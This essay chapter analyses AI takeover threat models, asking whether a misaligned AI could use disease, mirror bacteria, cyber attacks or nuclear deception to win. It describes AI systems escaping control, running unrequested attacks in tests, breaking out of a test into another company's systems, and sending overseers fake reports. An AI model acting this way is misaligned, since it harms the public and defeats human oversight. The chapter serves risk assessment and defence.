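People already know several ways to kill on a vast scale, so an AI that they trusted to run their laboratories might not need to invent anything as ambitious as a nanofactory. Using a known method could let it skip much of the research, but it would still have to get hold of the weapon while it was still weak, prepare it unnoticed, use it before anyone responded, leave people unable to fight back effectively and survive the result.

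### RAND's three cases

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in 2025. The report examines whether an AI could use nuclear war, disease or global warming to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of three hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed, and then tried to prove themselves wrong.

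| Case | RAND's finding | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for an AI to cause extinction | Some people would survive even if every warhead exploded |
| Engineered disease | Extinction is possible, and RAND could not say how likely | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Deliberate global warming | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear | Somebody would have to make a few hundred million tonnes of very powerful greenhouse gases while evading international monitoring |

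Nine countries together have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Vermeer writes that exploding them all would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and would not irradiate all the world's farmland. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. To leave only 5,000, the disease would have to kill all but one person in 1.6 million.

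The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's list of what an AI would need. It would have to aim at extinction, connect to the physical systems involved, persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and keep running without human maintenance. Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would fail without all four. None of the three disasters could cause extinction by accident.

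Forcing an enemy to surrender takes far less killing than causing extinction. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,000 people in Rotterdam, and the Dutch commander surrendered most of his forces that evening, although the country had about nine million people. RAND's finding that a nuclear war would leave survivors is therefore weak evidence that they could still resist. But Germany also had an army in the Netherlands that could disarm the losers and occupy their cities. A newly escaped AI could threaten similar destruction, but without an army it would need people to enforce the surrender.

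Extinction is easier than a killer move in one respect, because it has no deadline. The clearest example is global warming, which RAND took more seriously than nuclear war as a cause of extinction but which would make a very poor killer move. The gases would take time to produce and more time to heat the planet, and scientists would notice them in the air. In 2018 researchers reported that somebody was producing a banned refrigerant gas, after measurements showed about 13,000 tonnes a year of unexpected emissions. They later traced much of it to eastern China, and the emissions fell. Causing extinction would take a few hundred million tonnes of gas, more than ten thousand times the annual emissions they detected.

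The Sociable also quotes RAND's point that a disease would not have to stay more than 99 per cent lethal if somebody fired nuclear weapons at the remaining centres of population. This is a fair warning against judging each danger only by itself, but the attacker would then have to control both weapons, and governments guard nuclear weapons more closely than almost anything else they own.

### Mirror bacteria

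RAND left the disease case open. The most alarming recent warning about engineered organisms concerns mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many of life's molecules could come in either of two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of hands. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains that living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and use mostly right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars instead.

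*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* in December, argued that nobody should make mirror bacteria. The paper had 38 authors, including two Nobel laureates, and a 299-page technical report set out their evidence. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might escape many of the defences of humans, animals and plants. According to Common Dreams, the authors feared lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

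Several of the scientists who now warn against mirror organisms had previously hoped to create them. Companies use bacteria to make drugs, and viruses that infect the bacteria can ruin a whole batch. Those viruses probably could not infect a mirror bacterium, and amoebae would not recognise it as food, so it would also have few natural enemies outside the factory. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Adamala says that the properties that attracted her and her colleagues to the field now terrify them.

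Nobody has observed a mirror cell, so the argument relies on known biology and on experiments with mirror molecules. A mirror cell would be at a disadvantage because it could use fewer of the nutrients around it. kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life") reports that British scientific advisers noted that a mirror structure might also make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells. Even if the immune system could not detect a mirror bacterium, it would be much less dangerous if it grew badly in the body.

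Most of the response has been supportive. *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (Ireland, 2026) takes its title from the synthetic biologist John Glass, who said that nearly everyone agrees with that judgement. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists are now pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions. The UN secretary-general's scientific advisers warned in 2026 that the consequences could be catastrophic, and in July RAND proposed a strategy for preventing anyone from creating mirror life. These proposals would generally still allow research on individual mirror molecules, which may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

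A mirror bacterium would suit a misaligned AI better than a human terrorist, because it would threaten any person who released it but could not infect a machine. It would copy itself, so the attacker would not need much of it, and governments could not recall it. But a Think Global Health article by two of the *Science* authors puts the technology 10 to 30 years away, and The Straits Times reports that it would require major technical advances and large-scale investment.

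Those estimates assume that people do the research. An AI that thought much faster would shorten the work. But if experiments took three years in every ten, as in the imaginary project described earlier, a 20-year programme would still take six years. The AI would also have to buy unusual materials while regulators were looking for those orders. Nobody knows how quickly a mirror bacterium would spread. If it damaged crops and wildlife over many years, it could be a disaster for humanity without helping an AI to win quickly.

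### What novices managed in a laboratory

An attack with a more conventional disease would not require new biology, but it would still require physical work. RAND concluded that an AI would need either human helpers or general-purpose robots. Skilled biologists would be the best helpers but also the most likely to realise what they were doing. An AI would therefore benefit greatly from being able to guide untrained people.

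Hong and colleagues tested something close to this in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks. Of these, 77 could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other 76 had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6 per cent).

The AI models gave no visible advantage on the main measure, but the trial was too small to rule out a large one. If the models had doubled the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial of this size would have detected the difference less than a third of the time. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks.

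The age of the models is a more serious limitation. Developers have released much more capable ones since mid-2025, and no comparable trial with 2026 models has appeared. In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) already reported that some AI systems without safeguards outperformed experts on numerous written tests of virology. Hong's result is a reason not to treat such scores as evidence that a beginner can now do the work, since a model can answer test questions correctly without being able to see that a beginner's hands are shaking.

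The novices also decided for themselves what to ask the AI. A misaligned superintelligence would give the orders, and it might watch through a camera and correct mistakes as they happened. A killer move depends on how well an AI can direct people, which the trial did not measure. Researchers could run a trial in which the AI directs people through harmless tasks, which would be much more informative about this question.

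AI developers judge for themselves when a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but the company judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, although a company is unlikely to exaggerate the first of these findings to increase sales.

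These thresholds concern help for people who already want to cause harm. *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (Mount, 2026) summarises an expert roundtable on AI and biology that also focused on deliberate misuse. A well-resourced group has laboratories, staff and money, and needs knowledge. A newly escaped AI would have the knowledge but lack those resources, and evidence that AI can supply knowledge does not show that it could obtain them.

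### Stopping an outbreak

Suppose infections double every three days, roughly as Covid-19 infections did in many places in early 2020. If nothing slowed the spread, 100 infections would become eight billion after about 26 doublings, or 11 weeks. In practice the spread would slow well before everyone was infected, but the calculation gives a sense of how little time people might have.

Vaccines would probably arrive too late for the first wave. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid virus in January 2020, and regulators approved the first widely tested vaccines that December. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of the genome's release. Testing and manufacturing took nearly all the remaining time, so the experimental bottleneck that slows an attacker also slows the defenders. Health organisations now aim to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat, which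 would be much faster but still longer than 11 weeks.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude from such delays that biology favours the attacker. They write that cures take time to develop and that many viruses still have none. Their argument is convincing for drugs and vaccines, but people have other defences that work before anyone understands the disease.

One defence is to find the outbreak early. Laboratories can read the genetic material in sewage and look for any sequence that is rapidly becoming more common, even if nobody has seen it before. If infections doubled every three days, detecting the outbreak at 100,000 infections instead of ten million would give people about 20 more days to respond.

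They could use those days to hand out respirators (close-fitting masks with good filters). If each infected person would normally infect three others, and a respirator cuts the wearer's risk by 90 per cent, the outbreak shrinks once people wear them for about three quarters of risky contacts. The calculation is 3 × (1 − 0.9*f*) < 1, where *f* is the share of contacts in which the person at risk wears one. If each case would normally infect ten others, respirators alone could not quite stop the spread even if everybody always wore them. People would also have to meet less often or clean the air in buildings.

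Isolation is cruder but can be extremely effective. During the influenza pandemic of 1918, the governor of American Samoa closed its ports, and the territory recorded no deaths from the disease. In nearby Western Samoa, which let an infected ship dock, more than a fifth of the population died. RAND's researchers expected some communities to isolate themselves in any pandemic that threatened human survival, and saw this as the main limit on the harm a disease could do.

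People on a few isolated islands could preserve humanity without being able to stop an AI. But soldiers, power engineers and government ministers could isolate themselves too, especially if they had planned to. Crews of missile submarines on patrol would be isolated from the start. None of these people would need a cure to cut the electricity to a data centre. They would need to know that an AI was responsible and where it was running, so an AI whose killer move relied on disease would also have to hide its role or disable the survivors by other means.

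Hendrycks and colleagues describe a plan in which an AI hacks into humanoid robots, uses them to release several diseases at once, and then rebuilds industry at leisure while the survivors are too weak to resist. They call this path "simple", but it needs many capable robots, and they describe current robots as rudimentary. The AI would also have to survive the collapse of the society that maintains it.

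### Attacks on simulated networks

An AI can attack a computer without a laboratory or human helpers, and cyber attack is the field where current systems come closest to acting alone. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network to see whether models could carry out an attack on it. In April 2026 it reported that a model had completed all 32 steps of the attack in three of ten runs. In May the figure was six of ten.

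With so few runs, the improvement could be luck. If the chance of success had stayed the same, a rise at least this large would happen nearly one time in five. But completing even one run is striking. If all the steps were equally difficult and the model had one try at each, it would have to succeed at about 96 per cent of the steps it attempted in order to finish 30 per cent of runs, and at about 98 per cent to finish 60 per cent.

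The simulated company had no security staff trying to stop the intruder, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. This matters more in longer attacks. If defenders had a 5 per cent chance of noticing each step, an intruder would complete all 32 steps unnoticed about 19 per cent of the time. The test therefore shows that a model can carry out a long attack, but not whether it can do so unnoticed.

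In later tests by the Institute, models sometimes carried out attacks that nobody had asked for. The Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release with the company's cyber safeguards switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed such an attack on simulated targets outside its task by tampering with software that others would install. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this in 6.3 per cent of runs.

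OpenAI's own findings support this. In February 2026 it began treating a model as "High" in cyber capability for the first time, as a precaution, and on 1 September it named Astra its first model at the "Critical" level. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework reserved that level for models that could, among other things, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. Earlier, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

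A misaligned system could therefore plausibly meet the first condition of a killer move without new science. It is harder to say whether a cyber attack could decide a conflict.

### Whether AI favours attack or defence

Many people think that attackers have the advantage online, unlike in land warfare, where an invader traditionally needs about three times as many soldiers as the defender. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine published arguments for each side and 48 claims about the general character of cyber conflict, then considered how AI might affect each. He found 44 likely effects and concluded that there is no single answer to which side AI favors, because it will help attackers in some ways and hinder them in others.

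Some of the arguments sound contradictory but describe different parts of an attack. One is that attackers need only a single success, and another is that they must penetrate every defence. The first applies to breaking in, because attackers can choose among many targets. The second applies once they are inside and must get past the remaining defences to reach their goal.

The first argument applies much less to an attacker who wants to win a war. Suppose an AI attacks 1,000 power companies and has an independent 1 per cent chance of breaking into each. It is almost certain to get into at least one, which would be enough for a criminal who wanted a ransom. But it would probably get into only about ten, and the other 990 could keep the electricity on.

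Shared software can change this. If 900 of the companies use the same flawed program, the AI may be able to attack all of them after finding that one flaw. Lohn lists shared weaknesses like this among the attackers' advantages. The damage may not last long, though, as the recovery from the CrowdStrike failure showed.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI favours the attacker, at least against vital infrastructure. A power station or water company may leave a known flaw unrepaired for years, because it cannot stop its machines or because the firm that wrote the software has closed. An attacker needs to find only one such flaw, so the defender must deal with them all. Some damage would last long after the attack, since a large electrical transformer can take years to replace. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome web browser, is easier to defend.

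That exception suggests that AI is likely to help defenders where they can make changes quickly and attackers where they can't. The maker of a browser can run a flaw-finding model before attackers do and send out a repair the next day. A water company that updates its equipment once a decade gains much less from knowing about a flaw. Governments could reduce the danger considerably by replacing old equipment and keeping manual controls, though this is slow and expensive.

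Past experience gives some reason to doubt that cyber attacks can win wars. Lohn notes that their effects have generally been small and reversible, and that they played a limited part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine, where Russia preferred conventional weapons. He adds that this may underestimate their value for spying. A superintelligence could do far more than Russian hackers, but a power cut would still leave armies and their commanders alive, with a reason to fight back.

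RAND ran a series of exercises to find out how a government might react to an attack by AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the same scenario, each about two hours long. The participants played senior American officials advising the president. They first learned of a massive cyber attack from an unknown source. About a week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

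Many participants thought present capabilities would be inadequate. If a rogue AI was responsible, some responses might be nearly impossible because it would already have spread so far. These participants wanted secure communications, backups for vital systems, a faster way to analyse AI models and a plan for finding and shutting down infected machines. They believed the United States had not thought through such a plan or built the capabilities for it.

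The exercises are not evidence that an AI could spread, because the scenario assumed that it already had. They are better evidence about how uncertainty over the attacker's identity could delay a response. The officials' preferred responses depended on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, and some were incompatible. An attacker that concealed its identity might gain a week while its victims argued, or persuade them to attack somebody else. Because nuclear weapons exist, that mistaken attack could do far more damage than the original one.

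### Why a disarming strike is hard

In Bostrom's safe first strike, a state destroys its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can use them. A misaligned AI might want to do something similar. Nuclear states deter one another by threatening cities and armies. An AI may have neither, but nuclear missiles could destroy the data centres it runs on, so it would have a reason to disable the missiles or prevent anyone from deciding to fire them.

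Submarines are the hardest to destroy. Seawater blocks light and most radio waves within a short distance, so navies mainly have to listen for submarines, and the ones that carry missiles are very quiet. If each listening device could detect a submarine 10 kilometres away, it would take more than a million devices to cover the world's oceans. Navies don't need to search everywhere, but a submarine with long-range missiles can hide in an enormous area.

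The attacker also has to destroy every submarine at nearly the same moment. Suppose a country has ten at sea, and the attacker has an independent 90 per cent chance of finding and sinking each. The chance of sinking all ten is about 35 per cent. To raise it to 90 per cent, the attacker would need about a 99 per cent chance against each. An American missile submarine typically carries around 90 warheads, so an attacker that missed one could lose dozens of cities.

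Russia and China keep some of their missiles on large trucks. A missile from another continent takes about 30 minutes to arrive. In that time, a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could move anywhere within an area of about 2,800 square kilometres, slightly larger than Luxembourg. During the Gulf War of 1991, American and allied aircraft flew more than a thousand missions against Iraq's mobile missile launchers. A later study for the US Air Force could not confirm that they had destroyed any.

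An AI might instead try to disable the people and computers that give the orders. But each of the nine nuclear states has its own command system, so breaking into one would not give the AI access to another. These systems are largely separate from the public internet, and some states have arranged for their forces to act without orders from the capital. The United States has command posts in aircraft, and British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister tells the captain what to do if the government has been destroyed.

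RAND considered three ways AI might lead to a nuclear war. A government could deliberately give AI a role in nuclear decisions, an AI could deceive the people making those decisions, or an AI could gain unauthorised control of the weapons. Governments can choose not to give AI a role, and in November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

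Deception needs far less equipment than a disarming strike, so it is the route most open to a weak party. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because somebody had loaded a training exercise into them. Officers compared the display with data from satellites and radar stations, found no missiles and called off the alert within minutes. An AI would have to falsify data from several independent sources at once and also convince the officers. If it succeeded, it would start a war it could not control, and the missiles might hit the power stations it depended on.

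### Whether AI could change that

Hendrycks and colleagues think AI might produce two kinds of "superweapons". The first kind would give a state "subnuclear dominance", allowing it to defeat rivals without nuclear weapons while their nuclear deterrents still worked. Examples include advanced drones and a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's infrastructure. The second would remove rivals' deterrents and give its owner a "strategic monopoly", which is close to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. For example, AI might track every mobile launcher, make the ocean "transparent" by revealing where submarines are, or run a defence that shoots down any missiles that survive a first strike.

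This concern is strongest for the mobile launchers. Satellites, drones and hidden sensors collect far more images than people can examine, and AI can search them as they arrive. If an attacker could follow a truck continuously and redirect a missile in flight, driving away would no longer hide the truck in an area of 2,800 square kilometres. Such an advance would also make the failures correlated. A new method that found one submarine would probably find others of the same type, so a calculation that treats ten submarines as independent could be much too reassuring.

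*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) traces a confident version of this view to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expects the advantage from superintelligence to be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Part of his argument is that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. The paper contrasts this "dominance doctrine" with a "replacement doctrine", whose supporters expect AI to take over many jobs but not to produce a military technology that lets one side defeat all the others.

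There are good reasons for doubt. Better software can find a faint signal only if a sensor picked it up. Defenders can also respond, for instance by building decoys, moving their launchers more often or making submarines quieter, and AI would help them do this. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves suggest that AI could create a "fog of war machine" that hides real intentions and capabilities behind elaborate deceptions. A country could use such a machine to hide its missiles.

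Missile defence has a particularly poor record. The United States spent heavily on it during the Cold War, but an impermeable shield proved unfeasible, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. A defence that stopped 99 per cent of 1,000 warheads would let ten through. Nobody could test such a system against a full attack before relying on it, nor could they test a plan to destroy every submarine at once. An AI could run simulations, but they would include only the enemy defences it knew about.

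Nearly all these superweapons, like Bostrom's first strike, would require an owner that is already powerful. Ocean sensors, interceptors and fleets of drones are large industrial projects, and the people who describe them usually have the United States or China in mind. A misaligned system might do better to let a government build them and then take control, in which case its problem would be gaining that government's trust.

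*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it produced a very sudden leap in military power and undermined rivals' ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. If the improvement were gradual, other states could catch up or interfere. The paper adds that a nuclear state that saw the leap coming might attack first, with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons.

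The United States seriously discussed such an attack in the early 1960s, to cripple China's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to threaten similar sabotage against any rival that tries to dominate the world with AI, and they point out that a large data centre is easy to see from space. A misaligned system that was visibly developing a way to disarm the nuclear powers would therefore give several of them a reason to destroy it while their missiles still worked.

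## Keeping control after a strike, and slower routes to power

A misaligned AI that somehow disarmed the nuclear powers would still depend on people to dig fuel, mend power lines, drive lorries and make chips. If its attack killed or scattered those people, it could lose its electricity within weeks, even after winning the fight. A killer move has to leave the attacker in control, so this dependence weakens several of the moves that otherwise look most dangerous, above all engineered disease.

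AI Impacts applies the point to an AI that kills everyone before it can run its own supply chain. A system with long-term goals usually has to survive to pursue them, so it would be risking those goals as well as itself. An AI without such goals might not care whether it survives, but it would also have less reason to seize the world's resources. This doesn't rule out something like murder-suicide, which happens among humans.

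### What people supply

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR described in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter she edits, a "self-sufficient AI population" that would no longer depend on humans. This is a set of AIs, together with their chips, power stations, factories and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. It would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon, make the silicon into chips, build data centres and repair all of this as it wore out. AIs that killed every human before reaching this point would not survive either. But Cotra thinks it plausible that AIs could take over the world and keep control while people still did some of the physical work.

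A later post in Planned Obsolescence describes three thresholds in the automation of an industry. An industry reaches adequacy when machines can produce at least some output without human help. It reaches parity when removing the AIs would slow it down more than removing the humans. It reaches supremacy when removing the humans would increase output, as in chess, where a human partner now makes the machine play worse. Cotra says no major industry has passed even the lowest threshold. Modern farms rely heavily on machines, but without human workers the tractors would sit idle and everyone would starve. She thinks AI research may be close to adequacy, but making chips and electricity requires many physical skills that machines don't yet have.

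An AI could run on existing equipment for a while. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it recorded 220 interruptions from faulty chips or their memory in 54 days, a yearly rate of about 9 per cent. If every such fault were permanent, half the chips would be gone in a little over seven years. They would probably last longer, since some of the faults were likely temporary and an AI that couldn't buy replacements would run its chips more gently. Electricity is far more urgent. Spain and Portugal restored power within a day of their 2025 blackout because engineers were there to restart the grid. Without fuel deliveries and staff, most grids would probably fail within days or weeks.

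### One chip, one solar panel and two robots

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks an AI could survive without humans. He imagines that all humans drop dead at once and leave behind an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two remotely operated robots. The robots scavenge more chips and panels, and each new set runs another copy of the AI. They also build more robots from scrap. Solar panels last about 30 years. Ordinary houses contain usable chips, and data centres contain many more. Making new chips would take a long time, but nobody would be left to interfere. The AI could also use methods too slow for a business, such as drawing circuits with electron beams, which requires much simpler machines than chipmakers use now.

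Byrnes's opponent in this exchange objected that the grid would fail within two weeks. After Byrnes explained that his panels were not connected to the grid, the opponent accepted that the AI could rebuild industry slowly and painfully.

One solar panel would not supply enough power. A 400-watt rooftop panel averages perhaps 60 watts over a full day, and a powerful data-centre chip draws about 700 watts, so each chip would need around a dozen panels and some batteries. Today's largest models also need several such chips. Byrnes expects future AIs to use computing power much more efficiently, and a single suburb could supply a fair number of panels in any case.

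The robots are a weaker point, because a few early accidents could end the project. Suppose each robot builds two others, on average, before it breaks beyond repair, and that building and breakdowns happen at random. A group that starts with two robots then has a one in four chance of dying out. Starting with 20 reduces this to about one in a million. These figures assume that robots break down independently, so the risk to the larger group would be higher if a flood or a shortage of one kind of motor affected many robots at once.

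Recovery would also be slow. If the robots doubled in number every six months, two of them would take about nine and a half years to become a million. An AI could wait that long if everyone were dead, but RAND's researchers expected some people to survive almost any disaster, and survivors could smash solar panels. Byrnes therefore has a good answer to the claim that human extinction would always be suicide for an AI, but his scenario doesn't show that an AI could quickly gain control of a world that still had people in it.

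### How soon robots could do the work

An AI with millions of capable robots would find it much easier to keep control. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, disagree about when a self-sufficient AI population might emerge. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 per cent.

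Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, though Cotra accepts that these are not very useful yet. She suspects the main problem is their control software. If so, a sufficiently intelligent AI could make existing robots useful almost at once. Kokotajlo expects something similar. In an interview described by Rodriguez, he imagines superintelligences in a data centre steering today's best robots as they weld, screw and build.

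Lee thinks robots' bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, but this is much harder for robots than dancing. He also worries about reliability. A person can work for decades, but a robot might need to go back to the factory when a motor in its elbow wears out.

Suppose an AI population needs ten million working robots, and factories make 10,000 in the first year and double their output every year. If the robots never wore out, reaching ten million would take about ten years. If each robot lasted only a week, it would take nearly 17 years, because the factories would have to make about 520 million a year to keep ten million working. Poor reliability would therefore delay the AIs by years, but not indefinitely if production really kept doubling.

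Lee doubts that it will grow so smoothly. Six years before the interview, he saw Starship's small delivery robots working well and concluded that they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but they still aren't. Self-driving taxis have also taken years to spread since the technology started working. An AI in control of a country could ignore the need to make a profit and satisfy regulators, which these companies could not, but it would still have to build the factories.

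The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, but most repeat a narrow task in one place and rely on people to supply and repair them. Lee expects this pattern to continue, with machines doing 95 to 99 per cent of a job and a person doing the rest. That would suit a business very well, but a misaligned AI that wanted to be rid of people would still need them, because even the last 1 per cent of the work might include replacing broken parts.

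An AI might also lack the knowledge to make new chips. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs to do this work because the demand for chips is so high, and that a very capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. But the need to run experiments would again slow the AI down, while its existing chips were wearing out.

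Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain the AIs that exist now. She would like somebody to study the whole supply chain to count these people, then track how the number falls. Robots clearly can't replace them yet, so a plague that killed most of humanity this year would probably destroy any AI that depended on large data centres.

### Working for the AI

If people will do what an AI wants, it doesn't need robots to replace them. Lee imagines a society in which an AI makes every important decision and human workers wear cameras and earpieces that tell them what to do next. He thinks this might be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can. Rodriguez describes a similar stage, in which superintelligences coach unskilled builders through their phones.

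Cotra suggests that a few thousand human workers might be enough to help millions of machines. Lee expects an AI to need tens of millions, because the jobs are scattered across the world and an AI that needs copper from a mine in Chile needs somebody at that mine. The difference matters because an AI could perhaps recruit a few thousand people through bribes, threats and sincere conversion, but it would have to govern something like a country to command tens of millions.

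Byrnes thinks a superintelligence could do that, and points out that Stalin took control of the Soviet Union with only a human mind. His opponent replied that Stalin took years to do it and already held a powerful office. This suggests that an AI would do best to start from a trusted position, which fits the earlier findings on secret laboratories and superweapons.

Ruling over human workers would also restrict what the AI could do to them. It would have to feed them, keep most of them healthy and stop them from refusing to work, so a disease that killed at random would be a terrible weapon. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* therefore proposes a different order of events, in which an AI first takes over a country, then builds robots and their factories, and only then releases biological weapons. This plan would require years of governing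 but no miraculous technology.

### Hundreds of millions of copies

If an AI has to gather so much power before it attacks, it may not need a killer move at all. Karnofsky's argument in *AI could defeat all of us combined* depends on the fact that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. He assumes that training the first AI able to do any remote worker's job takes 10^30 calculations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 calculations per second. The computers that trained it could then provide

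10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

of running time. That is about 300 million years, so the developer could run roughly 300 million copies for a year. They would amount to between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population and would outnumber the American armed forces, including reserves, by more than a hundred to one. They could then earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the same ones.

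The result depends on the two assumptions. If each copy took ten times as much computing power, there would be about 30 million copies. Karnofsky was imagining an AI built around 2036, but more recent estimates are similar for earlier dates. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects that by about 2027 the computers used to train a model could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Three million copies at those speeds would do as much thinking as 30 to 300 million people, though Amodei says that slow responses from the physical world or from other software might limit them.

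Even hundreds of millions of AIs that could do the work of excellent remote workers would have no bodies, and they would run on machines that other people could switch off. Karnofsky argues that they would need a headquarters, meaning servers and factories that people could not easily shut down. Human allies might buy the property for them, so that it looked like any other business. Or the AIs might use the servers of the company that ran them, and send it fake reports so that it believed they were doing its work. Once the site had weapons and human supporters, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

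A slow start in building AIs might not prevent this. If people ran only a few AIs, many computers would be idle, and an escaped AI could rent or hack into some of them to run copies of itself. Karnofsky thinks it could do this while looking like a group of humans running a trading firm.

The AIs in this argument needn't be cleverer than a talented person, but nearly all of them must want the same thing and cooperate. People would also have a long period in which they own the computers, pay for the electricity and could decide to stop expanding.

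### The duller story and the book's story

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky's *AGI ruin* in 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking power from humanity. But he thought it very unlikely that the first serious failure would be a sudden attack with nanotechnology. Before any AI could do that, he expected weaker ones either to have killed people by less exotic means or to have greatly advanced human research.

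Christiano's reply is more hopeful than Yudkowsky's essay in one way, because he expected people to have better tools and earlier failures to learn from by the time the most dangerous systems arrived. But even if diamondoid bacteria are impossible, his reply offers little reassurance. He expected AI to go from having a large effect on the world to making it unrecognisable in years rather than decades, with a real chance that it would take only months.

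The scenario in Yudkowsky and Soares's book is closer to Christiano's picture than the beaker-of-proteins scenario is. A company called Galvanic trains a model called Sable, which gets a copy of itself out of the company's control, acquires money and finds people to work for it. Sable still needs human industry because it can't yet replace it. It releases an engineered virus that gives people cancer, and the survivors turn to AI for treatments. Governments and companies hand over computing power, and robots take the jobs of people who have died. Much more powerful technology comes only afterwards, when Sable no longer needs human help.

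Yudkowsky and Soares present this scenario as one illustration of how humanity might lose, not as a prediction of the details. Unusually, the virus makes people more dependent on AI instead of destroying them at once, which leaves people alive to keep the electricity running. But this requires a longer plan, in which Sable has to escape, stay hidden, run a biological project through human helpers and avoid blame for the disease. Barak and Edelman's doubts about long-term strategy apply much more to these steps than to hacking.

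### Losing control without a fight

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could gradually lose power to AI without anyone planning it. Economies, states and cultures serve people, they argue, partly because they depend on people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI can fill all these roles more cheaply, that incentive weakens. A government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to please its citizens, much as a government with enormous oil revenues can often ignore them.

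The economic and political effects could reinforce one another. Companies that no longer employed many people could still pay for political influence, and new laws might then help them automate further. Anyone who refused to hand decisions to AI would lose business to competitors who agreed, so people might be unable to stop even if they saw what was happening.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegating work to machines doesn't by itself mean humanity has lost power, because people may still be able to replace the systems, overrule them or change the institutions that use them. Disempowerment is permanent only if people can no longer do any of these things.

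I don't think gradual disempowerment is inevitable, because voters and owners would begin with nearly all the legal power and could use it while it was still effective. But gradual disempowerment also matters to the question of a quick win. If a misaligned system waited while people automated their mines, power stations and armies for their own reasons, they would have done the hardest part of its plan, and a strike that would be suicidal for the system now could then be safe for it.

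### Rival AIs and human defenders

All the slower routes give other parties, including other AIs, time to act. Karnofsky accepts that a balance of power is a reasonable answer to many stories about one company's AI conquering everyone. But he doesn't think a balance of power helps if different companies' AIs have goals unlike ours and are willing to work together.

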